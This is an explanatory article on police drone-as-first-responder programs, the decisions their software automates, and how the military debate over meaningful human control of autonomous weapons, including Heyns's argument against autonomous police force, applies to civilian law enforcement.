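# Police and border drones: autonomy and meaningful human control in civilian law enforcement

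## How police drones work and which decisions they automate

Police drones are small uncrewed aircraft, usually battery-powered and lighter than 55 pounds, that carry a camera and stream live video. Many departments keep them in patrol cars, and officers fly them by hand, within sight, to search a field or map a crash. A newer kind of program, drone as first responder (DFR), sends a drone from a fixed site to an emergency call, often before officers arrive. Many DFR drones are kept in a dock, a weatherproof box where the aircraft launches, lands and recharges with nobody present. The remote pilot, the person legally responsible for the flight, may sit at a desk miles away. Nearly all the drones in these police programs are unarmed. Border agencies also fly drones.

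Software now does much of what a drone pilot used to do. This raises the question of whether people keep meaningful human control, a question diplomats and lawyers first asked about weapons in war. Meaningful human control means that people decide on the use of force with enough knowledge, time and power to intervene, and that they are accountable for it. A drone with only a camera applies no force, but someone still chooses whether to send it over a neighborhood, whom to film, and what to tell armed officers about the footage. Software can take over some of these choices.

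### A short history

DFR began in Chula Vista, a city of about 277,000 people in San Diego County, California. *Chula Vista Police Department's Unmanned Aircraft System Program* (Hickman and Jenkins, 2024), a case study for the US Justice Department, traces it to a 2016 police shooting in a neighboring department. Chula Vista responded by sending plainclothes officers in unmarked cars ahead of uniformed officers to look over dangerous scenes and report back. Drones later took over that scouting job.

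The Chula Vista Police Department launched the first drone as first responder (DFR) flights from a single rooftop in October 2018, according to *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023). In 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the department to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the pilot cannot see the aircraft directly, and by late 2021 four launch sites covered most of the city. The program passed 25,000 missions on May 8, 2026, according to the department (Chula Vista Police Department, 2026).

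Other cities followed slowly. King and colleagues counted at least 16 active programs in August 2023. The pace increased in spring 2025, when the FAA shortened its approval process and dropped the requirement for a human observer at the launch site, according to a series in the trade outlet Police1 sponsored by the drone vendor Flock. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies held the necessary waivers, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. However, an agency can hold a waiver without running a program. The Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center (CJTTEC), which the Justice Department funds, knew of no exact count but estimated in its guide for police agencies, *Drone as First Responder*, that several dozen programs were operating.

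Big cities have since adopted the model too. Los Angeles began a trial on July 16, 2025 and made the unit permanent on August 13, 2026, according to LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* page. Dallas started on May 21, 2026 with eight drones at fire stations, each covering a two-mile radius, according to Police1's *Dallas police, fire departments partner on new emergency drone program*. Tucson began a one-year trial at the start of December 2026 for fires, serious crashes, swift-water rescues and similar emergencies, according to Cree's *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*. In 2022 DRONERESPONDERS, an American group that promotes public safety drones, announced that it would work with UAS Norway to spread the model abroad.

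### One flight, from the call to the landing

When someone calls 911, a call-taker types the details into the computer-aided dispatch system, the department's running record of calls. If the department has linked that system to its drone control software, the record is automatically copied onto the software's map as a marker with a time, an address and coordinates. Skydio's *How to use DFR Command*, the instructions for one widely used control program, shows this sequence almost step by step.

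The marker can also appear before the dispatch record does. Some services let officers hear 911 calls live. Others use AI to transcribe and summarize a call while the caller is still talking, and use the result to put a marker on the map. Gunshot detectors, plate readers (camera systems that read license plates and check them against lists) and officers' body cameras can also add markers. A department chooses which of these to connect. Without them, the pilot reads an address off a dispatch screen and types it in. Skydio reported in August 2026 that Los Angeles averages more than 9,000 markers a day, or about six a minute. Most cannot lead to a flight, so a person or software has to choose which ones do.

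In most programs a person decides whether to launch a drone. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a communications operator listens to the live call and runs through a mental checklist: the type of call, the drone's line of sight, the officers' safety, and whether an early look would help. The operator then asks a pilot on one of two rooftops to launch. In Chula Vista, the officer at the drone desk can send a drone after hearing the call, or a patrol officer on the way to the scene can request one. St. Joseph, Missouri, trained its dispatchers as drone pilots. Weather and airspace can rule out a flight regardless of the call, and sensors on the dock can help determine whether they do.

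In one part of the instructions for launching from a Skydio dock, the pilot selects the marker, picks from a list of available drones with their distances and battery levels, and presses "Launch" on the flight screen that opens. In another part, the drone starts flying as soon as the pilot picks it, with no mention of a launch button. Anyone approving a program should find out which click commits the aircraft, because that is the last moment when a person can refuse the flight rather than recall it. That moment is short, as Skydio's *Dock for X10D* (2025) advertises 20 seconds to get airborne.

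From there the drone flies to the marker, maintains its data link and avoids obstacles without manual input. It flies directly to the marker unless the pilot has set a standoff distance, in which case it stops short of the scene. The pilot can also have the camera turn toward the marker on the way. Optional geofences, which are boundaries drawn in advance, keep the drone out of certain areas, and an optional ceiling limits its height. The pilot's screen shows alerts about nearby air traffic and, according to Skydio's *Remote Flight Deck Overview*, offers full manual controls throughout.

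When a drone loses its link to the pilot, its software takes over and begins an automated return. The cause can be mundane. The Department of the Interior's *Handheld Radio Interference* (2026) bulletin warned crews that a radio within 12 inches of the Skydio X10's controller could cut the connection and trigger an automated return.

Chula Vista's original arrangement was far more manual. When Hickman and Jenkins's team visited in 2021, an officer at headquarters steered the drone and worked the camera, while a contractor on the roof usually handled launch and landing and could take over at any time. The FAA considered the contractor the pilot. According to King and colleagues, someone was stationed on the roof because an officer indoors might not notice a low-flying helicopter unless it crossed the drone's camera view.

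Local policy determines whether the camera records on the way to a call. Los Angeles starts recording when the drone reaches the location or person of interest. Chula Vista bars operators from pointing the camera down until the drone is over the scene of the call, a police spokesman said in *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, UAS Vision's reprint of a 2026 San Diego Union-Tribune report. Other departments film the whole outbound flight or let the operator decide.

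Once the drone reaches the scene, people again do most of the work. Software streams the video to officers' phones and car computers. The operator aims and zooms the camera, describes the scene over the radio, and takes requests from the officers on their way, who may want another angle or an announcement over the drone's loudspeaker. During the week and on special event weekends, Miami Beach splits this job between a civilian employee, who flies the drone and studies the video, and a sworn officer, who handles the radio. Sometimes the video shows that no officer needs to come, and the department cancels the patrol car. Otherwise officers arrive and take over, with the drone still overhead.

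When the call ends or the battery runs low, the drone returns to its dock, either on the pilot's command or automatically, and recharges without help. Some docks cannot swap batteries, so the drone has to wait while its battery charges. Software then tags the footage with flight details and can upload it to the department's evidence system. Chula Vista also posts a map and a short explanation of every mission on a public website. A pilot who spots something on a camera feed can create an incident manually and launch a drone in response, but Skydio warns that these incidents do not appear in the dispatch or evidence systems. An auditor may therefore find the reason for such a flight only in the drone program's own log.

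### Five decisions inside the word "autonomous"

CJTTEC uses "autonomous" both for a launch that a gunshot detector triggers with minimal human intervention and for software from the manufacturer BRINC that flies a drone to an address staff type in or a pin they drop. Only in the second case does a person decide to send the drone. Tucson's newspaper calls that city's aircraft "autonomous drones," and EFF sees a national shift toward "AI-based autonomous drone use." A city council couldn't tell from either phrase what it was being asked to approve, because "autonomous" could refer to automating any of at least five separate decisions.

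The decision *whether to fly* covers launching a drone, choosing which call it responds to and diverting it to a more urgent one. Software that fully automates this step, called automated dispatch, is already on sale. According to CJTTEC, software from Aerodome, now part of Flock, can determine whether a 911 call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one.

Decisions about *how to fly* cover the route, height, obstacles, return and landing. These are the most automated decisions, and automating them is probably the easiest to accept, since avoiding a power line doesn't require judging anyone's conduct.

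*Whom to watch* covers where the camera points, which person the drone follows, and for how long. Tracking software can follow a target after a human has picked it, so a department should ask about target selection and tracking separately.

Deciding *who someone is* includes judging what they are holding and what they seem to be doing. Software already does some of this. EFF reports that Flock turned its drones into flying license plate readers in 2025. In the best-known DFR stories, people made these judgments, with mixed success. In 2019 callers reported a man with a handgun outside a Chula Vista taco shop. The drone operator first told officers that he was acting strangely, then saw him light a cigarette with the "gun," and the officers approached without drawing their weapons. In another Chula Vista case, drone video showed a woman firing what looked like a gun near the ocean. Police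 blocked the parking lot and ordered everyone out of her car with their hands raised, and only then learned from the passengers' shouts that it was an airsoft gun. The department counts both cases as successes, and the video did help officers plan in the second, though it did not show them that the gun was a toy. Both accounts come from the department, which Hickman and Jenkins note had not formally evaluated the program.

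Officers on the ground still decide *whether to use force*. DFR drones carry cameras, lights and speakers, and some can deliver naloxone or a defibrillator. The published policies of Chula Vista, Brookhaven and Montgomery County, Maryland, rule out arming them. An unarmed drone can still affect the decision, as the taco shop case shows, because officers may act on what the operator tells them.

A drone can rank high on one of these decisions and at zero on another. The table compares three arrangements.

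| Decision | Chula Vista in 2021, flown from headquarters | Skydio dock with a pilot at a desk | Miami Beach's trial of automatic backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to fly | Officer at the drone desk, or on request from patrol | Pilot selects the call and the drone | Software, on a signal from an officer's body camera |
| How to fly | Officer steers; rooftop pilot can take over | Software; pilot can take over | Software; staff can take over |
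| Whom to watch | Officer aims the camera | Pilot; software can aim at the marker | Software flies to the officer; staff watch the scene |
| Who someone is | People, from the video | People, from the video | People, from the video |
| Whether to use force | Officers on the ground | Officers on the ground | Officers on the ground |

### In the loop and on the loop

Two terms from the debate over military weapons describe how a person controls a machine. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action before the machine takes it, and *on the loop* if the machine acts unless they stop it.

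Chula Vista's drone launches have a human in the loop. The drone stays on the roof unless an officer hears the call and decides to send it.

Miami Beach has been testing the other arrangement for traffic stops. When an officer asks for backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position and Skydio's software picks up the signal. A drone then launches, flies to the officer and starts streaming without anyone steering it. Staff at the control desk are on the loop, which means they can take over but the drone doesn't need their approval to launch. The process still starts with a human decision, the officer's request for help, even if nobody at the desk reviews it. When a gunshot detector triggers the launch directly, there is no such request.

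The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to individual decisions rather than to a drone as a whole. On an ordinary dock flight, the same pilot is in the loop for the launch and on the loop for the route a few seconds later.

A department cannot tell from a vendor's description alone whether the drones it is buying will launch automatically or only when a pilot decides. In early 2026 Skydio advertised that its links to gunshot detectors and other alert systems could "automatically initiate" launches. By August it was describing links to the same kinds of systems as a way to give an authorized pilot the information needed to evaluate an event and respond. The product, its settings or only the marketing may have changed. A buyer would have to see the configuration to know, and would need to check again after each update, because Police1 reports that many agencies are moving toward automatic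 dispatch for selected 911 calls.

A person in the loop may also contribute very little to the decision. In Omaha, gunshot alerts appear directly on the map for nine drone docks, and the pilot launches from the alert. Such alerts often arrive before anyone has called 911. The pilot can refuse to launch, but may know only that a sensor registered a sound like a gunshot, and where.

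## What meaningful human control requires in the military debate

The Omaha pilot has a counterpart in the military debate, where people have worried for more than a decade about a soldier who fires because a computer has indicated a target. In 2015 the defense analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described that role as "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on." *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes the line to explain why having a person in the loop does not guarantee control. The person may lack the information or options to change what happens, or may be able to influence only the less important parts.

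The London campaign group Article 36 has used the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013 in its work on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human action. Governments and scholars adopted the phrase but defined it differently. They disagree mostly about how soon before force is used a person must make the decision, and how much an organization's procedures can do in that person's place.

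### Control over each attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" is too general to design a weapon or train a soldier from. Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes broke the demand into parts in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for diplomats. They start from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, does not supply that control.

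They then say that human control over any technology is stronger when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. Predictability depends on the setting as well as the machine, because a commander can foresee less when a weapon operates in a more complex environment, over a wider area or for longer. Reliability includes failing safely, since every tool breaks eventually. Transparency means that operators can find out what goals a system is pursuing and why it acted, through an interface that suits ordinary users under working conditions.

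The operator also needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology, and the place where it will operate. For example, a commander may have a good missile and understand it fully, but not know that a school has moved into the target building.

A person must also start the process while the information behind the decision is still current, and there must be a way to intervene in time afterwards. Roff and Moyes accept that another system may intervene when events move too fast for people, so "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. This is a large concession, since an automatic cut-off could meet the requirement for intervention with nobody watching.

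Their last requirement is accountability. People and the organizations that build and field the system must know in advance that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do. Roff has suggested treating near-term autonomous weapons like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. If an animal causes harm, its handler may have neglected a duty to train and care for it.

Article 36 asked for control "over individual attacks," and Roff and Moyes defend that requirement by citing the law of war. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that people must judge each attack separately, at the tactical level, where units fight. A general's approval of a whole campaign would not be enough, and a weapon could not move from one attack to the next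 without a human order.

The law does not fix the size of an attack. One attack can include several strikes on several objects, and a military could call a month of strikes on scattered radar sites a single attack. Roff and Moyes admit that the boundary is open, but they see this as a reason to adopt the requirement. Without it, militaries could broaden the meaning of "attack" with each advance in autonomy, until humans made almost no judgments about particular strikes.

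The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, calls for meaningful human control over a weapon's "critical functions." Roff and Moyes list these as identifying, selecting and applying force to targets. On this view, a missile raises a special problem if it picks its own target, but not if it only steers itself. The ICRC wants binding international rules that preserve human control over the use of force.

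### The American standard of "human judgment"

The United States avoids the word "control." The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wording other militaries use. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight," though its wider doctrine also speaks of meaningful human control. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility.

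The choice between "judgment" and "control" matters because a commander can exercise judgment once, when deciding to switch a weapon on, and have no control over it afterward. The directive permits this if the weapon passes review. In 2021, a US Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that policy required a human to authorize each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, said the colonel was "simply wrong."

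The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation, even when an operator is watching and can override it. On-the-loop weapons are therefore autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find, track and rank candidates, present them to the operator and time the shot. Officials and commentators routinely conflate these categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

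Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, environments or targets can require a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the process for urgent military need. Weapons that are only semi-autonomous do not need this senior review. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous even if software proposes the target and a soldier merely confirms it by pressing a button when a light goes on. The review therefore focuses more on weapons that act without a person's approval than on approvals given without real judgment.

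Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having policies but called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. The directive's central phrase also lacks a clear definition, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* noted in July 2026. The Senate panel's bill would fill this gap by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Operators would also need adequate monitoring data, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

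The directive is under revision. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite, including the risks of shortening testing or limiting operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell in early September 2026, so it is worth checking whether a new text has replaced the 2023 wording before citing it.

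The 2023 version of the directive covers weapons that apply lethal or non-lethal force, but it excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It could apply to a military drone armed with a chemical spray, but would not apply to one that carries only a camera.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of meaningful human control that engineers could use and that would also apply outside war. They drew on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who set two conditions for people to be responsible for their actions. First, the process that produces an action must respond to reasons. An agoraphobic person who sees a strong reason to go outside and help someone, but can't, doesn't meet this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, which it isn't after brainwashing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part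 of the process by which people act, and adapt the two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. If a commander has a reason to hold fire when children are near a target, the system must detect whether children are present, and its behavior must change with the commander's reasons. A good record doesn't prove that a system can do this. In one experiment, a program learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and did so well. But it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

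The reasons a system tracks need not be its operator's. A self-driving car may be under meaningful human control even when it disregards its driver's reading of the traffic rules, because it follows the reasons of the public authority that made the rules. Changing a system's surroundings can also improve tracking. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane.

*Tracing* means that what the system does leads back to at least one person who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be present when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving well at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

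A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a police department buys software that flags guns in drone video, and the software is reliable below 200 feet but not above 300. The department's drones never fly above 200 feet, so the software meets the tracking condition because it responds to guns and ignores phones, as officers want. The vendor's engineer knows about the height limit but thinks the police are responsible for how they use the product. The police supervisor accepts that responsibility but has never heard of the limit and has no way to find out about it. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the software and accepts responsibility for its use. This has caused no harm yet, but if the supervisor raises the flight ceiling to 400 feet, nobody is in a position to prevent the resulting errors.

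The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the software has learned to flag people standing in the dark because most of the armed people in its training pictures were photographed at night. Tracking then fails, but tracing still holds if the engineer had the test results that would have revealed the error and knew that the public would rightly blame whoever missed it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a tracing failure has the same structure as the gun detector case. In their example, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the weapon can do. Training the commanders or giving the programmers a share of the responsibility could fix this.

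Operators also have a duty. Before starting work, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the aircraft's automatic systems will let the pilot do what the job requires. A pilot who skips this check and later can't avoid a collision may be responsible for that omission. Designers, in turn, have a duty to give operators a system they can realistically check.

A use of force can meet both conditions and still be wrong. A commander might knowingly choose a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this weapon meets both conditions, since it does what the commander wants and the commander understands what it will do. Control ensures that someone is properly to blame for the attack.

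### Is the phrase too vague?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control, so they could not tell which laws or design rules followed from it. Diplomats also have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Roff and Moyes reply that critics fixate on the word "meaningful," which only indicates that governments still have to decide how much control is enough. They argue that this decision is political, but that officials can meanwhile compare technologies on predictability, information, timeliness and accountability. A requirement to comply with existing law is no more precise, because states can reinterpret terms such as "attack."

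This answer is reasonable for negotiators, who have years to settle a threshold, but less useful to an operator. Tracking and tracing add structure, but people can still disagree about which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them. Whoever approves a particular system has to set the numerical thresholds.

### Is control spread too widely to locate?

Modern militaries divide decisions about the use of force among many people. Planners choose objectives, analysts study targets, lawyers review them and commanders approve them, often well before anyone releases a weapon. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has argued that a debate focused on the final operator overlooks this process. The operator may be acting on other people's work and have little to add to it.

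According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Mark Roorda argues that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, even if nobody makes a decision at the moment of attack. If a commander uses it elsewhere, responsibility leads back to that decision. Other scholars, including Peter Asaro, insist that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

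Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. They agree with Roorda that a person can have control from a distance and in advance, and that an organization's rules help create responsibility. But a procedure can't guarantee that the commander understands the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says a general would first have to assess, among other things, whether the weapon can operate lawfully in that place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general may sign the form without being able to judge any of these. People who rely on computers may also feel less responsible for the result, regardless of the rules.

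Roff and Moyes take the stricter view that control at the strategic or operational level can never replace control over the particular attack, because information becomes more outdated and less detailed the further the decision is from the time and place of the strike.

Even if Ekelhof is right about how militaries work, the demand for human control still stands. But an investigator who examines only the last person to press a button may miss the decision that mattered, and an organization that cites its long chain of approvals still has to show who in that chain had enough information to refuse.

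### The November 2026 conference

Most of this argument has taken place around the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons. Its members ended their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Decisions require consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The legal news service Jurist reported that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a negotiating mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and held that existing law already covers these weapons.

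Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Delegates gave the convention's Group of Governmental Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The group will also recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, a choice states put off until the drafting is finished. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

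The compromise commits governments to writing provisions, which may force them to specify what human control requires. But the drafting may continue until the end of 2028, and the result may not be legally binding. A police chief or council member who needs a standard before then has to build one from the existing proposals.

### Five control questions

These sources support five questions that a department can ask about each automated decision separately.

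The question *Can a person refuse this step?* comes from Article 36's call for control over individual attacks and from Roff and Moyes's rule that a weapon needs a new human order for each attack. Approving one step should not count as approving the next. The US directive gives this question the least support because it allows some weapons to choose targets after activation.

Roff and Moyes hold that the people in control need to know the purpose, the technology and the place. The directive also requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained on the system, and to teach them its limitations under realistic conditions. Under the directive, the controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will perform.

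People need enough time to exercise meaningful control. Roff and Moyes require timely action and the potential for timely intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person may be psychologically unable to respond well under the circumstances. None of them gives a minimum time in seconds, so a drone program has to determine its own by timing people at the actual task.

*Can they stop or reverse it?* The directive requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions off. A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or request more input. The Senate panel's bill would add a fail-safe for manual control. The military sources focus on stopping a weapon because nobody can reverse an explosion. For police, the question also covers reversal, because a pilot can recall a drone and a department can delete footage.

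*Who answers for it?* Roff and Moyes require accountability, and tracing adds that the person who answers must have been able to understand the system and must have known beforehand that they would be responsible. Investigators could check that person's account against the records of target selection that the Senate panel proposed.

Tracking belongs with the question about knowledge. It has no separate question because all five are about people, while tracking concerns what the machine responds to. An operator who doesn't know that the software is reacting to snow doesn't know enough, however much training and time the department provides. Only tests with huskies in the snow would reveal the problem.

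## What carries over to policing and what does not

The five control questions come from a debate about war, where the law allows soldiers to kill people who are not threatening anyone at that moment. Police officers have no such permission and must justify force by what a particular person is doing. Whoever controls a police weapon therefore has to know more about that person than a soldier has to know about a target.

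### Status in war, conduct in policing

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs fighting in an armed conflict. Human rights law applies at all times, but on the battlefield the more permissive law of war determines which killings count as arbitrary. In ordinary policing, outside armed conflict, only human rights law applies.

The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because of who they are. A fighter who is taking a bath or smoking a cigarette is still a lawful target, though one who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight is not. Soldiers may not aim at civilians, but they may launch an attack that they expect to kill some, as long as the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage.

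Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, calls the wartime approach "categorical" targeting and contrasts it with the duty under human rights law to "individuate" force. In war, the category "enemy fighter" can justify an attack, but categories such as "armed man" and "gang member" do not give a police officer a reason to shoot.

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990, set out the rules for police. Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and may use force only if other means fail or have no promise of working. The force must be proportionate to the offense and to the officer's legitimate aim. Officers may fire at people only to deal with a grave threat of death or serious injury, and may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life." They must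 identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time to heed it, unless that would endanger someone or be pointless. Afterward they must get medical help to the injured and report what happened.

In the law of war, proportionality means weighing harm to civilians against military gain, but in policing it means weighing harm to the person subjected to force against the interest the officer is protecting. Police may not kill a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, even if shooting is the only way to stop the escape, because protecting property does not justify killing someone.

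The principles are not a treaty, but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* reports that many of their key norms are widely regarded as binding international law. The principles cover all officers with police powers, especially powers of arrest or detention, including border agents who have them. American courts judge police force by the Constitution's test of reasonableness, so an American department that wants to meet the UN standard has to write that standard into its policy.

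### One drone, two people

Suppose an armed drone can recognize weapons and fire without human approval. An army sends it over a front line, where its camera detects a man in enemy uniform walking away from the fighting with a rifle on his back.

The soldier in charge must establish that the man is an enemy fighter, that he isn't surrendering or out of action, and that an attack won't cause excessive harm to nearby civilians. The soldier does not have to find out whether the man intends to shoot anyone, and has no general duty to warn him or try to capture him first.

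Suppose a police department flies the same drone over a street where a man is holding a kitchen knife. The software correctly identifies the knife, but the man may be threatening a neighbor, threatening to hurt himself, or walking home from a restaurant job. The operator must also know whether anyone is within the man's reach, since an imminent threat normally means one that is seconds away. Officers may be able to talk to him, clear the street or wait.

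If a man slashes at a police drone, the police may not use deadly force against him, because he is attacking property. If he lunges at a passer-by, deadly force may be lawful, but only if nothing less would stop him in time. If the shot hits another passer-by, the department cannot justify the harm as "collateral damage," because human rights law has no such concept.

The contrast is less sharp in a war against fighters without uniforms, where soldiers also have to judge from behavior whether someone is a fighter or a civilian holding a piece of metal. But once they have established that someone is a fighter, they can rely on that finding for some time.

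A man with a knife can become a lethal threat and stop being one within seconds, which matters for the dispute over whether a commander can exercise control in advance. A military commander may be able to approve an attack on an enemy position an hour ahead, but a police chief cannot approve shooting the man that early, because the facts that would justify it do not exist yet. Once they do, the operator has very little time to check them.

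Most of these questions remain when a drone carries pepper spray or an electric-shock device instead of a gun, though the stakes are lower. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, said when he presented a report on police drones in 2014 that even force unlikely to kill must be the minimum the circumstances require, according to the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* (2014). The UN principles also call for careful evaluation of less-lethal weapons to limit the danger to bystanders.

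### Heyns's argument against autonomous police weapons

Heyns, a South African law professor, argued that fully autonomous weapons have even less place in policing than in war. He called a weapon fully autonomous if its release of force is not under meaningful human control. He presented the argument in a talk to diplomats in Geneva in May 2014 and developed it into a journal article in 2016. The talk is reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects UN reports and speeches on the subject.

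He starts from the police's duty to protect the public, including the person they are trying to arrest. To do that, they generally have to be on the spot. An armed drone cannot handcuff anyone or bandage a wound. In his 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, he pointed out that unmanned systems generally do not allow for capture, which leaves force as the alternative. This premise counts against remotely piloted weapons as well as autonomous ones, because a remote pilot is not on the spot either.

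Heyns's second premise is that human rights law requires a separate assessment of each use of force against each person, whereas the law of war requires one assessment per attack, however many strikes the attack includes. A police operation that uses force against five people therefore requires at least five assessments, and a supervisor cannot approve the uses of force as a batch.

He then doubts that machines can make these judgments, because the judgments depend on whether a person really means to carry out a threat. This was a forecast, and AI has improved greatly since he made it. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, repeats the claim and adds that a system without emotions could not predict the emotions of others. That doesn't follow, since software can predict many things it does not experience.

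Human Rights Watch is more convincing on how people behave around machines. Someone facing an armed robot may not know what to do and may show fear, which the robot could misread as a threat. Protesters may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point. A test could show whether software can cope with such cases, so this part of Heyns's argument could weaken as the technology improves.

The fourth premise concerns self-defense. Police officers who kill often claim they feared for their own lives. Heyns points out that nobody can make this claim for an unmanned system, because the law allows intentional deadly force only to protect human life.

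Heyns's last two premises would apply even to a machine that never misjudged anyone. One is that a killing is arbitrary, and therefore violates the right to life, unless a human being has reasoned about it. He supports this by pointing out that legal systems around the world entitle people affected by an official decision to have someone hear them and apply their mind to the case. Nobody can appeal against a fatal shot afterward, so the person must at least be able to appeal to the officer's humanity beforehand. He calls the requirement that the decision-maker be human a hidden assumption and admits that the law has rarely stated it, so a government could reply that it never agreed to such a rule.

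The other is accountability. Under human rights law, failing to hold anyone to account for an unlawful killing is a further violation of the right to life. Heyns thinks people can answer only for what they control, so whenever a weapon that nobody controls killed someone by mistake, this second violation would follow.

UN bodies have since taken up parts of the argument. In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the UN expert on freedom of assembly, wrote that officers policing assemblies must remain "personally in control" of the release of force. In 2020 the Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at assemblies. Human Rights Watch cites both. The committee's statement covers only lethal force at assemblies, so it does not settle the case of the man with the knife.

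Heyns accepted some automation. He imagined several police snipers who have each chosen an armed hostage-taker as a target. Firing at different moments would endanger the hostages, so a computer releases all the shots together once every sniper has a clear line. He considered this meaningful human control, because a person made each targeting decision and the computer only timed the shots. He contrasted it with an autonomous system that disperses a crowd, where people would have little control over each shot. For cases between these two, he put the burden of proof on the state to show why it had not used a person or a remotely controlled system instead.

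### The machine that can afford to wait

Heyns had already described the main opposing argument in a 2013 UN report, reprinted in the same chapter. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once, out of an instinct to survive. A robot has no life to defend, so it "can shoot second," moving closer and firing only if the stranger fires first.

This seems even more attractive for policing. A frightened officer may shoot a man who turns out to be holding a phone, while a machine could let him come closer and check again what he is holding.

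But the wartime version of this argument does not transfer directly to policing. Although a military robot may return fire when an enemy shoots at it, a police robot may not kill someone merely for shooting at a robot. It would therefore have to hold its fire unless a person was in danger. In that case, waiting could put the person at greater risk. If a man with a knife is two steps from a child, the child gains no extra time from the fact that the robot does not need to protect itself.

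The patience also comes from having nobody at the scene. A drone's remote pilot is in no danger and can wait as long as software could. The reply is therefore a good argument for keeping officers at a distance, but it gives no reason to let software decide when to fire.

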